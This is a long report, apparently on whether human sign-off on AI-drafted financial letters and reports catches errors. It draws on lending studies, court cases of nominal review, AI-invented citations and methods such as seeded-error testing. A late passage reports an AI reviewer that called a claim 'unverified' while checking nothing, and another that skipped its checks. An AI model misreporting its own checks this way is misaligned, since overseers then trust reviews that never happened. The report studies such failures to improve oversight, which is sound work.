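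The researchers then recruited customers visiting two of the bank's branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. Each customer received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans, and a lottery determined who would be paid for one of their decisions. Customers chose once without advice and again after receiving it. One group got the AI's advice, a second got the advice of a banker working with the AI, and a third got that same advice but was told only about the banker.

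On the four loans where the AI gave the same advice alone as it did jointly with a banker, customers' final choices matched that advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. It was 21 points for the riskier loans and too small to distinguish from chance for the safer ones. Concealing the AI's role made no significant difference, so customers were probably responding to the banker rather than to the idea of two advisers checking each other. A later online experiment, in which everyone received the same advice, suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the adviser rather than a belief that the advice was more accurate.

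In this case the extra trust paid off, because both versions of the advice were right on seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that a banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by 45%. They calculated this on a logarithmic scale, which gives heavy weight to choices that ended with almost nothing, so it doesn't mean that the average customer took home 45% more. Customers were investing the researchers' money rather than their own savings. They were told that the joint advice came from one banker, but it was the most common answer among all the bankers who had assessed the loan, which made it less erratic than one banker's advice would be.

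Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers when the AI is unreliable. If the adviser's name on a pension letter makes the client more willing to accept the recommendation, a nominal review could be worse than an honest label saying that nobody had checked it. The experiment can't confirm this, because it included no false statements for customers to find and did not measure how carefully they read.

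### Experience among accountants

The lending studies provide little evidence about experience, because the officers in Zhejiang had similar backgrounds. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) provides some. Choi and Xie worked with a company that sells AI accounting software, surveying 277 accountants and analysing hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used AI provided 55% more client support a week and moved about 8.5% of their time from routine data entry to other work, such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

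The software attaches confidence scores to its output. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept the output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. The warning's usefulness therefore depends on who receives it. CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as saying that less experienced accountants may also make the opposite mistake and "under-utilize the AI's suggestions", which reduces their gains too.

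These firms had chosen to use AI and may already have been better organised than others. The survey has a similar problem. According to Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), nine of the 277 accountants worked for a partner firm and almost all the others used its software. Choi and Xie added a controlled experiment to address the selection problem, but have so far reported only preliminary pilot results.

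More detailed ledgers and a faster close are also incomplete measures of quality. In the insurer's reconciliation, the controller who wrote "Reviewed, no exceptions" would have closed the month sooner than the one who looked up three cheques, and the ledger would have been just as detailed even if it included a $90,000 cheque that didn't exist. Choi and Xie's field data show that accountants got more done and that experienced ones intervened more selectively, but not how many errors either group caught.

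Experience may also become scarcer. *Generative AI and Professional Judgement* (2025), a case study of an accounting practice, argues that working with AI may widen the gap between experienced and less experienced staff. MIT Sloan asks how firms should prepare for accountants who have never worked without AI. A senior accountant who knows when to distrust a suggested entry probably learned this by making thousands of entries, work that firms are now giving to software.

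### From loan recommendations to letters and reports

None of these studies counts the errors a person found in a written document. Research on accountants who use generative AI for drafts and summaries is mostly about how they work and what worries them. Scottish Financial Review's *Gen AI will make mistakes, say 72% of accountants* (2026) reports on one such study, which ran for a year for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland. The 72% who feared errors may well be more careful as a result, but their worry doesn't show that they find the errors.

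A loan recommendation is also much easier to review than a letter. It consists of a decision and three numbers, and the officer can change any of them without reading eight pages. The lender later sees whether the borrower repaid, so officers can learn from their mistakes. The pension adviser may never find out that a recommendation was wrong, and the compliance officer rarely learns what investigators made of a report. The officers in Zhejiang also had more time. Each approved an average of 792 loans in 2024, or about three per working day, compared with eight letters a day for an adviser who has forty a week, though the officers also handled applications they refused.

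The value of private information probably carries over best. The adviser has met the client and knows things the system missed or never had. In the lending studies, officers obtained much of their information in a meeting held for that purpose, so a firm shouldn't rely on the adviser's memory. A ten-minute call to ask what has changed since the questionnaire would probably uncover the wedding. The compliance officer usually knows the importer only from the bank's files, but could speak to the employee who manages the account, much as the loan officers spoke to the employee who took the application. That employee may well know that the owner has a second company.

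Visible inconsistencies are less likely to help reviewers catch a language model's errors. A lending algorithm that lists its reasons can expose a conflict between them, but a language model that wrongly assumes a client is single will write an eight-page pension letter consistent with that assumption, leaving no contradiction for the reviewer to notice. Reviewers would have a better chance of catching the error in the Home Depot memo, which shows one product line outselling the whole company.

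Freedom to disagree is harder to compare, because most of these people were not approving finished work. The officers in Zhejiang had to set an amount, a rate and a term for every loan they approved, and the bankers in Yang and colleagues' study gave their own recommendation before they saw the AI's estimate. Disagreeing took them little more effort than agreeing, whereas the compliance officer needs far longer to disagree than to file. The lending results therefore apply best to a firm where the adviser decides what to recommend before the system writes the letter, and least to one where the adviser first sees the case as a finished letter with an "approve" button.

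## Cases in which sign-off failed

People were approving finished documents at great speed long before AI systems wrote them, and some later had to testify about how they did it. Their testimony, along with computer logs and internal records, gives details that field studies rarely have, such as what was on a reviewer's screen and for how long. In the foreclosure, debt-collection, Robinhood and Cigna cases, people approved work with little or no review, while people at Citigroup looked at what they were approving and still let through enormous mistakes.

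### Foreclosure affidavits

In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home. The lender usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by an employee who claims personal knowledge of the loan. When millions of borrowers fell behind after 2007, lenders needed huge numbers of these statements, and a few employees signed most of them.

In the best-known case, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. In a June 2010 deposition (questioning under oath before trial), he told a lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, a borrower in Maine, that he checked the figures but did not read the rest of each affidavit or look at the documents attached to it. He also did not sign in front of a notary, although the affidavits said he had.

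The judge withdrew the foreclosure ruling against Bradbury and ordered the lender's side to pay the legal costs of the deposition. Maine's highest court later called the affidavit an example of a "reprehensible practice". GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and similar testimony emerged about other large lenders. In February 2012, five large lenders agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of that was relief for borrowers, and the settlement covered other abuses as well as the signatures.

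The lenders maintained that most of the borrowers were in default, and they may have been right. But the affidavits were false even when the debts were real, because the signers claimed to know facts they had never looked up. The settlement required signers to review the loan records, barred lenders from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste, and made lenders check a statistically valid sample of affidavits at least every quarter.

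### Debt-collection lawsuits

US courts have spent three decades deciding how much work a lawyer's signature implies. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans debt collectors from misleading people, and a letter that appears to come from a lawyer is misleading if no lawyer was really involved.

Philip Jackson was the part-time general counsel of a collection agency that sent about a million letters a year for a company selling magazine subscriptions. Several of these letters went to Christ Clomon, who allegedly owed $9.42. Jackson had approved the wording and the mailing procedure, but a computer reproduced his signature and he spent no time on any individual letter. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the signature falsely implied that Jackson had formed an opinion about Clomon's debt. Clomon won $1,000, the most the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act allows without proof of loss,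 plus $2,975 in lawyers' fees, according to LexPlug's *Christ Clomon v. Philip D. Jackson*.

In a later case, *Nielsen, Ann L. v. Dickerson, David D*, the lawyer did look at the accounts, but for only about three seconds each. According to the appeals court's opinion, David Dickerson reviewed a page listing forty debts in about two minutes. The court ruled against him in 2002.

The most detailed record comes from a New Jersey case in which the law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock over a credit card debt of about $8,000. Non-lawyers and software had checked that Bock was alive, not bankrupt and living at the right address, then filled in a standard one-page complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. The complaint went into a queue for Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer who approved the firm's New Jersey complaints. Gulko compared the complaint on one monitor with a summary of the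 client's data on the other. If they matched and there were no warnings, Gulko typed "GD", for "good", and the system added an electronic signature.

*Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014) concerned an attorney's review of a complaint against Bock. The attorney, Gulko, reviewed 673 complaints on 20 October 2011 and approved 663. Computer records showed that Bock's file was open for four seconds. Judge McNulty wrote, "Whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it."

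McNulty did not object to automation, and wrote that the Act does not "mandate drudgery". But nobody had done the part that needed a lawyer. The complaint's first claim was that Pressler's client, a company that buys debts, now owned this one. No person or computer at the firm had checked the agreement that transferred the debt, or Bock's contract with the bank. Gulko's second monitor didn't help, because it displayed the same data that staff had used to fill in the complaint. A match between the two screens showed only that staff had copied the data correctly. An adviser who checks the pension letter against the AI system's own summary has the same problem.

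Under McNulty's test, a lawyer who signs a complaint must have drafted it or read it carefully, and made enough inquiries to believe in good faith that the facts and the law support it. The earlier checks by staff did not count towards this. Pressler objected that nothing in the complaint was false. McNulty called that a red herring, since the complaint misled by implying that a lawyer had taken a meaningful part in preparing it.

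Bock's damages were again $1,000. On appeal, the federal agencies that enforce the Act supported Bock, arguing that "under any conceivable standard, four seconds is not enough" (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015)). The appeals court set the judgment aside in 2016 without deciding whether four seconds was enough, because the Supreme Court had just clarified what harm a person must suffer to sue. McNulty found that Bock had suffered such harm and restored the judgment in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017).

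A thousand dollars does not deter a firm that files hundreds of complaints a day, but regulators can seek more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that had filed more than 350,000 collection suits in five years with 8 to 16 lawyers at a time. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), one lawyer signed about 138,000 of them in two years, and the firm expected its lawyers, who mostly checked spelling and grammar, to spend no more than a minute on each.

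The firm and its three main partners agreed to pay $3.1 million. The CFPB also got an order barring them from suing unless a lawyer had reviewed specified documents about the debt, and requiring the firm to keep a record of the review. This is more demanding than the minimum record under FINRA's supervision rule, because the order specifies what the reviewer must read. But as the collection lawyers' trade association NARCA (2015) pointed out, the firm admitted no liability and no court ruled on the facts. The minute per lawsuit is therefore still an allegation, unlike Gulko's four seconds, which are an established fact.

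### Robinhood's options approvals

The brokerage app Robinhood had written procedures that required a specially qualified principal to approve each customer who wanted to trade options. Options are contracts to buy or sell a share at a set price, and the procedures required approval because inexperienced investors can lose money on them very quickly. In practice, according to the settlement text that Singer reprinted in *Securities Industry Commentator*, Robinhood relied on algorithms that it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by those principals.

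FINRA found that the bots often accepted inconsistent or illogical information. For example, software that checks each answer separately would accept a 20-year-old's claim to have traded options for four years, which a person would probably question. Robinhood approved thousands of customers who did not meet its criteria or whose applications contained warning signs. The principal spent no time on applications that only a bot handled.

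FINRA could prove this without timing anyone, by comparing Robinhood's procedures with its practice and the approved applications with the firm's own eligibility criteria. In June 2021 Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was FINRA's largest at the time, though it also covered system outages and misleading information given to customers.

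If Robinhood's procedures had said that software approved most accounts, the firm might still have broken FINRA's rules on options, but it would not have had a written control that it wasn't carrying out. Firms that adopt AI drafting can have the same problem if they keep a procedure written when advisers composed every letter.

### Cigna's claim denials

US insurance laws generally require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, were rejecting claims in bulk without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month.

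Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete", according to ProPublica. The Cigna Group says on its website that the process, called PxDx, applies after treatment to common, relatively cheap tests and procedures. Software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis codes that Cigna's published policies accept. If they don't match, the claim fails, and the doctor can resubmit it with an updated code. Cigna says the process speeds up payment because claims with the right codes go through automatically.

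If this account is accurate, 1.2 seconds may be long enough, because the software has already done the comparison and a doctor would have nothing to add. But that is an argument for having no medical review, and patients object that Cigna said there was one. In one of the lawsuits that followed, patients pointed to Cigna's policies, under which a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary (InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*). Resubmitting a claim also corrects an error only if the patient or the doctor takes the trouble to do it.

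No court had decided who was right by late August 2026. Such cases are hard to bring because patients who receive a refusal can't easily tell which process produced it. The Californian lawsuit began in July 2023 and has since shrunk. Judge Dale Drozd ruled that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Another plaintiff left on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two.

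Twelve days later, the remaining parties reported in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The lawyers had also begun questioning Cigna's staff under oath, together with lawyers from a parallel case in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the plaintiffs ask by 29 October for permission to represent other patients and that Cigna's response be due in January 2027. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

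### What the time per item proves

Dividing a person's working time by the number of items they approved gives the most time they could have spent on each, on average. The table shows this figure for four of the signers, assuming eight-hour days, five-day weeks, 21 working days a month and no other duties.

| Signer | Volume | Most time the volume allows | Other evidence of the time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
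| Stephan, GMAC | 10,000 documents a month | 1 minute | Testimony that Stephan read only part of each affidavit |
| Gulko, Pressler | 673 complaints in a day | 43 seconds | 4 seconds on Bock's complaint, from computer records |
| The Hanna firm's main signer | 1,300 lawsuits a week | Just under 2 minutes | No more than 1 minute expected, according to the CFPB |
| Cigna's busiest doctor | 60,000 denials a month | 10 seconds | 1.2 seconds on average for all the doctors, from internal documents |

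Workload is a lenient test because it measures the time available for review rather than the time spent. Gulko's workload left him more than ten times as long for each complaint as the computer recorded for Bock's. A pension adviser who has 52 minutes for each letter would pass the test even after approving all forty at once on Friday afternoon. A log of how long each letter was open is much better evidence, and a firm that drafts letters with software probably already has one.

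A short review is not always an inadequate one, though. McNulty wrote that the four seconds might have mattered less if Gulko had already known what was in the card agreement or the transfer of the debt. An adviser who has met the client three times may need only ten minutes to check a letter that would take a stranger an hour. It is safest to infer that a review was inadequate when the time was too short even to read the document, as it was for the complaint against Bock.

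A long review time proves very little, because an adviser can leave a letter open without reading it. If a firm set a minimum of ten minutes per letter, its log would soon show letters open for ten minutes, whether or not anyone had read them. Judges in the debt cases also looked at which documents the lawyer had opened, a test that is harder to satisfy by accident. For the letter to the newly married client, the most useful log entry would show whether the adviser had opened the notes of the latest meeting.

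Time targets can show who is responsible for a hurried review. A later ProPublica report, republished by the US doctors' organisation PNHP, described internal Cigna dashboards that in early 2022 listed a handling time of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues saying they could not do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job." Four minutes might be enough for a simple request. But if a manager sets a target and the reviewers say in writing that they can't meet it properly, it is hard to blame the reviewers alone.

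### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

None of these time tests would have caught Citibank's mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders in August 2020. The bank was handling payments on a loan to the cosmetics company and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the loan in full three years early.

Citibank required three people to approve a payment of this size. One entered it, a second checked it and a third, a senior manager, gave final approval. The payment was unusual because Revlon was rearranging part of the loan. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the repayment to an internal Citibank account. To divert it, they needed to fill in three fields in the software. They filled in only the one labelled "principal", and all three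 people believed that this was enough. Before approving, the manager wrote in an email that the principal was going to the internal account.

The manager considered the right risk but reached the wrong conclusion. All three approvers shared the same mistaken belief about the software, so the second and third approvals added almost no protection.

Before the final approval, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, with a prompt to continue. The same warning would have appeared for a correct payment, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank. A message showing the total would have been hard to miss, since it would have read $902 million instead of the intended $7.8 million.

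Staff noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Citibank sued them. The emails, the screens and the approvers' testimony were made public at the trial. In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that the lenders could keep the money, partly because they had reasonably believed that a sophisticated bank would not make such a mistake. An appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022 on grounds unrelated to how well Citibank's staff had checked the payment.

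The same failure could happen at the pension firm. If the adviser, the adviser's manager and a compliance officer all believe that the AI system reads the meeting notes before it fills in the client's marital status, each of them could study the letter carefully and approve it for the same wrong reason. To catch the error, one of them would have to check the status against a source that doesn't depend on that belief, such as the notes or the client's answer to a direct question.

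### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for value, which created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's systems automatically blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Several stock indices fell briefly.

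The trader had first seen a pop-up warning that contained 711 separate messages. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss all the messages at once without reading them. British regulators fined Citigroup's businesses a total of £61.6 million in May 2024 and cited the number of warnings as evidence against the firm. Citigroup had already known about some of the weaknesses in its trading controls.

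The automatic block stopped more than half of the order, but the 711 messages stopped none of it. A trader who regularly sells large collections of shares will see long lists of trivial warnings and learn to close them. In the experiment by Accenture and MIT, a moderate amount of highlighting helped people find errors, but the volume was far lower than this. A drafting tool that marked every sentence in the pension letter as "please verify" would give the firm a record of having warned the adviser, but would probably have no other effect.

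The firm would do better to block letters that carry the most serious risks, as Citigroup's system blocked the $255 billion. The firm could hold a letter when two documents conflict on whether the client is married, and leave minor points as suggestions. Such a block works only for conflicts that software can detect, and it has to be rare enough that staff don't look for a way around it.

### AI drafts that people approved

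Public cases about AI-drafted financial advice letters or suspicious activity reports are hard to find. The closest involve consultants' reports and legal documents in financial disputes.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California lawsuit against an insurer, a lawyer for the policyholder used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief. The lawyer sent it to colleagues at a second law firm, who used the material in the brief without knowing where it came from. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About 9 of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases cited did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute, said he had found the brief persuasive until he looked up the cases. When he asked about the two nonexistent cases, the lawyers submitted a corrected version that still contained other AI errors. In May 2025 Wilner ordered the two firms to pay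 about $31,000.

On 6 June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with a claim for about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. Of 45 references in the claimant's documents, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it. This reversed the usual arrangement, in which the client relies on the professional's work, but the solicitor had still signed the documents. The court referred the solicitor to the profession's regulator.

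Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar problem with a report for the federal employment department, which had paid about A$440,000 for a review of a system that penalises jobseekers. The report came out in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book that seemed outside the colleague's field and turned out not to exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. On 3 October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which had 14 fewer references and disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee and said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

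In November 2025 the Canadian news site *The Independent* reported false citations in another Deloitte report, a health staffing plan that the province of Newfoundland and Labrador had bought for about C$1.6 million. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of the citations.

Courts and journalists could show without a log that review had failed in these cases. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two, so a published reference to a non-existent source is good evidence that nobody looked it up. Invented references therefore reveal failed review much as errors that a firm might plant on purpose would, except that the public finds them before the firm does.

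The invented footnotes are weaker evidence about the rest of Deloitte's document. A consultant might study the findings closely and leave the footnotes to an assistant, so Deloitte could be right that its conclusions were sound. But the department had paid for conclusions based on evidence, and once some of that evidence turned out to be invented, it could no longer rely on Deloitte's approval for the rest.

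These cases are also unrepresentative, because the errors that become public are mostly the ones that were easiest to catch. Anyone can find out online that a book doesn't exist, but finding out that a pension letter left out a wedding requires access to the client's files. The compliance officer's report is even harder to check because it is confidential. Reviewers who missed the easy errors are unlikely to have caught many of the others.

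### Why cases can't give a failure rate

Estimating how often sign-off fails requires knowing how many faulty documents reviewers stopped and how many they approved. Cases reveal only some of the approved ones. Gulko rejected 10 complaints on the day he approved the one against Bock, and nobody sued over those 10.

Whether a failure leads to a court case also depends on factors unrelated to how common it is. Debt collection has produced many rulings on human review partly because the Act awards damages without proof of loss and makes a losing collector pay the other side's legal fees. Without those rules, a lawyer would have had little reason to take on a dispute over $9.42. Pension clients have no equivalent right to sue over a nominal review that did them no harm, so a lack of such cases is weak evidence of how advisers work.

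The Hanna firm's records come closer to showing how often sign-off failed. The firm dropped more than 40,000 suits after serving them on consumers, roughly one in nine of those it filed. The CFPB believed the firm often dropped suits because it could not prove the debt. But it might also have dropped some good claims because pursuing them would have cost more than they were worth. And most consumers either didn't respond or agreed to settle, so nobody tested the claims against them.

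In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Citigroup had credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024. The employee who entered the payment and a second employee assigned to check it both missed the error. A third caught it an hour and a half later by noticing a problem with the bank's balances, rather than by looking at the payment form the other two had approved. Citigroup reversed the entry before any money left the bank. According to the newspaper, Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, down from thirteen the year before. The bank keeps that count internally, and most firms' counts of their own near misses, if they have them, are never shared outside the firm.

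## How a firm can test whether its reviewers catch errors

A firm can test whether its reviewers catch errors in ways that court cases don't allow, because it decides which drafts they see and can recheck the ones they approved. The table ranks seven kinds of evidence the firm could collect, strongest first.

| Evidence | What the firm learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | The detection rate | Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones |
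| Independent repeat review | The residual error in approved work | The second reviewer misses errors too |
| Later complaints and corrections | Real errors that a named person approved | Most errors never come to light |
| Sources opened | Which checks the reviewer can't have made | People open documents without reading them |
| Edits made | Which errors the reviewer fixed | A sound draft needs no edits |
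| Time per item | Which reviews were too short to be real | People leave documents open |
| Approval patterns by reviewer | Where to look first | Good drafts and careless reviewers produce the same pattern |

Seeded errors come first in the table because the firm already knows the right answer. The bottom four rows come from activity logs, which a firm can use to identify a nominal review but not to prove that a review was substantive.

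### Seeded errors

A pension firm could run the test like this:

1. Someone outside the advisers' team chooses a client's file and confirms that the AI draft is correct.
2. That person makes a faulty version, using a kind of error the AI system has made before.
3. The faulty letter joins an adviser's queue, looking like any other.
4. The adviser approves, edits or rejects it, and the software stops it from going any further.
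5. The adviser learns that it was a test, sees the error and reviews the correct letter.

The firm should count an error as found only if the adviser corrected or named it. Otherwise an adviser could score well by sending letters back with a note saying "please check again".

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which examines how far those companies let AI do their research, proposes a similar measure for AI developers. It would count the planted flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. A pension firm with an AI checker should likewise plant its errors before the checker runs. Otherwise, it may test advisers on mistakes that the checker would have removed.

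A firm that tests its reviewers only with easy errors will overestimate how well they do. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewing tools by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the tools found them immediately, so Litvak made harder ones by deleting text as well as altering it. The best tool then found 71, and all the tools together found 93. The seven that none of them found were all deletions. A bank that planted only wrong figures would not learn whether its compliance officers notice when a sister company has been left out.

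Planting an error can also leave clues that make it easier to catch. In one of Lijo's tests of an AI reviewer, some drafts contained another company's figure, so the same number appeared twice. The reviewer caught 89% of those errors when it could look up at least one source line, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. In the pension letter, changing "married" to "single" in a finished draft might leave a paragraph about the spouse's pension. It would be better to give the AI system the old questionnaire and let it write the whole letter for an unmarried client.

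To plant an omission, the bank would remove the sister company from the draft but leave it in the records that the officer can search. A second person should confirm that the omission matters and that an officer could find it. If no officer could find it, missing it is not evidence against the officer being tested.

The firm also needs test drafts with nothing wrong in them, because a reviewer who objected to everything would find every seeded error. The tool that found 71 of the errors in Litvak's study made 512 comments in total, and Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were mistaken.

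### How many seeded errors a firm needs

Suppose an adviser misses a share m of errors. The chance of finding n seeded errors in a row is then

(1 − m)ⁿ

An adviser who misses 5% of errors has a 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, chance of finding 59 errors in a row. If an adviser finds all 59, the firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the adviser's miss rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, the adviser would have to find all 299 errors in a set of 299. For other targets, the number of errors needed is roughly 3 divided by the target miss rate.

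If the adviser misses even one error, the result no longer supports the same claim about a 5% miss rate, which would then require finding 92 of 93. The firm also has to set the number of tests beforehand, because a firm that keeps adding tests until the figures look good will sometimes succeed by luck.

If an adviser finds 45 of 50 errors, the estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 96%, so the firm can't rule out that the adviser misses one error in five. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many tests, so finding 180 of 200 errors would narrow it to between 85% and 93%.

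These calculations assume that the seeded errors are a random sample of the errors that matter. A test with fifty versions of the same wrong fee would only show how well reviewers catch that kind of error. A team's pooled result also doesn't apply to each member, because a team with four careful advisers and one careless one can still score well.

If an adviser reads forty letters a week and 3% of them contain planted errors, the adviser will take about a year to see 59 errors and nearly five years to see 299. Most firms will therefore have to measure teams instead of individuals, or accept wide confidence intervals.

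### Results from airport screening

Airports have long tested security staff this way. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added picture. In the EU, screeners who score below a threshold must take extra training.

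The largest test of whether these scores predict how well screeners find real prohibited items is *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025). They analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners found 79% of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding a real item.

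So the scores help predict performance on real objects. But screeners found a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so a screener who scores 90% probably finds fewer than 90% of real weapons. A bank should likewise expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of real errors than of seeded ones.

Individual scores need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured their reliability, the share of the variation between screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has a reliability of

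kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups. Doubling that number would raise the reliability to about 0.82. Psychologists recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. By the last half-year, 189 images per screener were needed for a reliability of 0.7 and 728 for 0.9, and no screener had seen that many.

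The requirement rose because most screeners were finding about nine in ten images, so there was little difference between them to measure. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), also recommended pooling results to get a large enough sample and using many test items that represent the real threats.

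Projecting fake weapons onto airport X-ray images also makes weapons a less rare sight for screeners. This is part of the reason for doing it, because people miss more of what they seldom see. Planting errors in financial work may likewise improve the review being tested. If so, the measured detection rate applies only while the testing continues, and a firm that tests for one quarter and then stops can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching as many errors.

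Testing is of little use if nobody collects the results. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in 2016 that airports had not sent all their test results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software. The missing data limited the security agency's ability to use the results to improve training.

### Independent repeat review

Repeat review tests whether reviewers catch the errors that the AI system actually makes. The firm draws a random sample of approved work and gives a second reviewer the source files, without the first reviewer's name, notes or changes. For a suspicious activity report, the second reviewer lists what the report should contain before reading the approved version. A third person settles disagreements about whether a difference matters.

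In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center introduced a similar method for firearms evidence, called blind verification, in which the second analyst does not know what the first one found. Under the PCAOB's Practice Alert No. 11, auditors also repeat a manager's analysis, but they can see the manager's work, so their check is less independent.

The main weakness of a second review is that the second reviewer may miss the same omissions as the first. The firm can partly correct for this by planting errors in the second reviewer's sample. If second reviewers find material errors in 4% of approved reports and catch 80% of the planted ones, the firm can estimate that about 5% of approved reports are faulty. That estimate is probably still too low, because errors that one reviewer has already missed tend to be hard to spot.

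The calculation for seeded errors also applies here. If second reviewers find nothing wrong in 59 randomly chosen reports, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its approved reports are faulty, provided the second reviewers miss nothing. The firm should also sample cases that officers closed without filing a report, since wrongly closed cases never appear among the reports.

### Complaints and corrections

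When a client complains or an employee corrects an old letter, the firm can trace the error back to the sign-off. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a useful template, although it is about research at AI companies. For each AI output, the company would record what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, and how serious any defects were. It would also record whether someone found each defect during review, after review but before use, or after use.

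In the pension example, the firm would link the complaint about the missing spouse's pension to the draft, the approved version and the log of what the adviser opened. It would then have strong evidence, for that one letter, of whether the AI system introduced the error, whether the adviser missed it and whether the adviser had looked at the meeting notes.

One complaint per thousand cases is poor evidence about the other 999, because clients complain only about errors that they notice. Complaints might also rise because of a newspaper article rather than because the advisers' work has got worse. For suspicious activity reports, which customers never see, the bank has to rely on amended reports, later alerts about the same customer and questions from investigators.

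### Activity logs

If the log shows that an adviser approved the letter without opening the meeting notes, the adviser did not check the client's marital status there. The adviser might have remembered the wedding or phoned the client, so the firm should ask before drawing a conclusion. An entry showing that the adviser opened the notes is much weaker evidence that they checked the client's status, because they may have looked at the wrong page or not read the notes at all.

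Lijo's experiments illustrate how useful it is to know which sources a reviewer did not open. An AI reviewer checked drafts after reading that 3% contained an error, when 30% did. In 29 of 40 reviews it looked up nothing. Across this test and two variations, the reviewer missed 16 errors, all in reviews where it never opened a source line that exposed the mistake. Whenever it did open such a line, it corrected the figure. People read less reliably, so an opened source is weaker evidence that a person checked the figure.

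In one variation, the AI reviewer had instructions to treat claims about the drafts' past accuracy as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified but checked nothing. A sceptical note in a compliance file deserves no more trust than those reviews unless the log shows that the officer also opened the records.

Counting a reviewer's edits can understate how many errors the reviewer noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of cases without one. The revisions alone would suggest that the experts could barely distinguish incorrect assessments from correct ones. A firm should therefore ask reviewers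 to record their doubts as well as their changes, and should count factual corrections separately from changes to punctuation.

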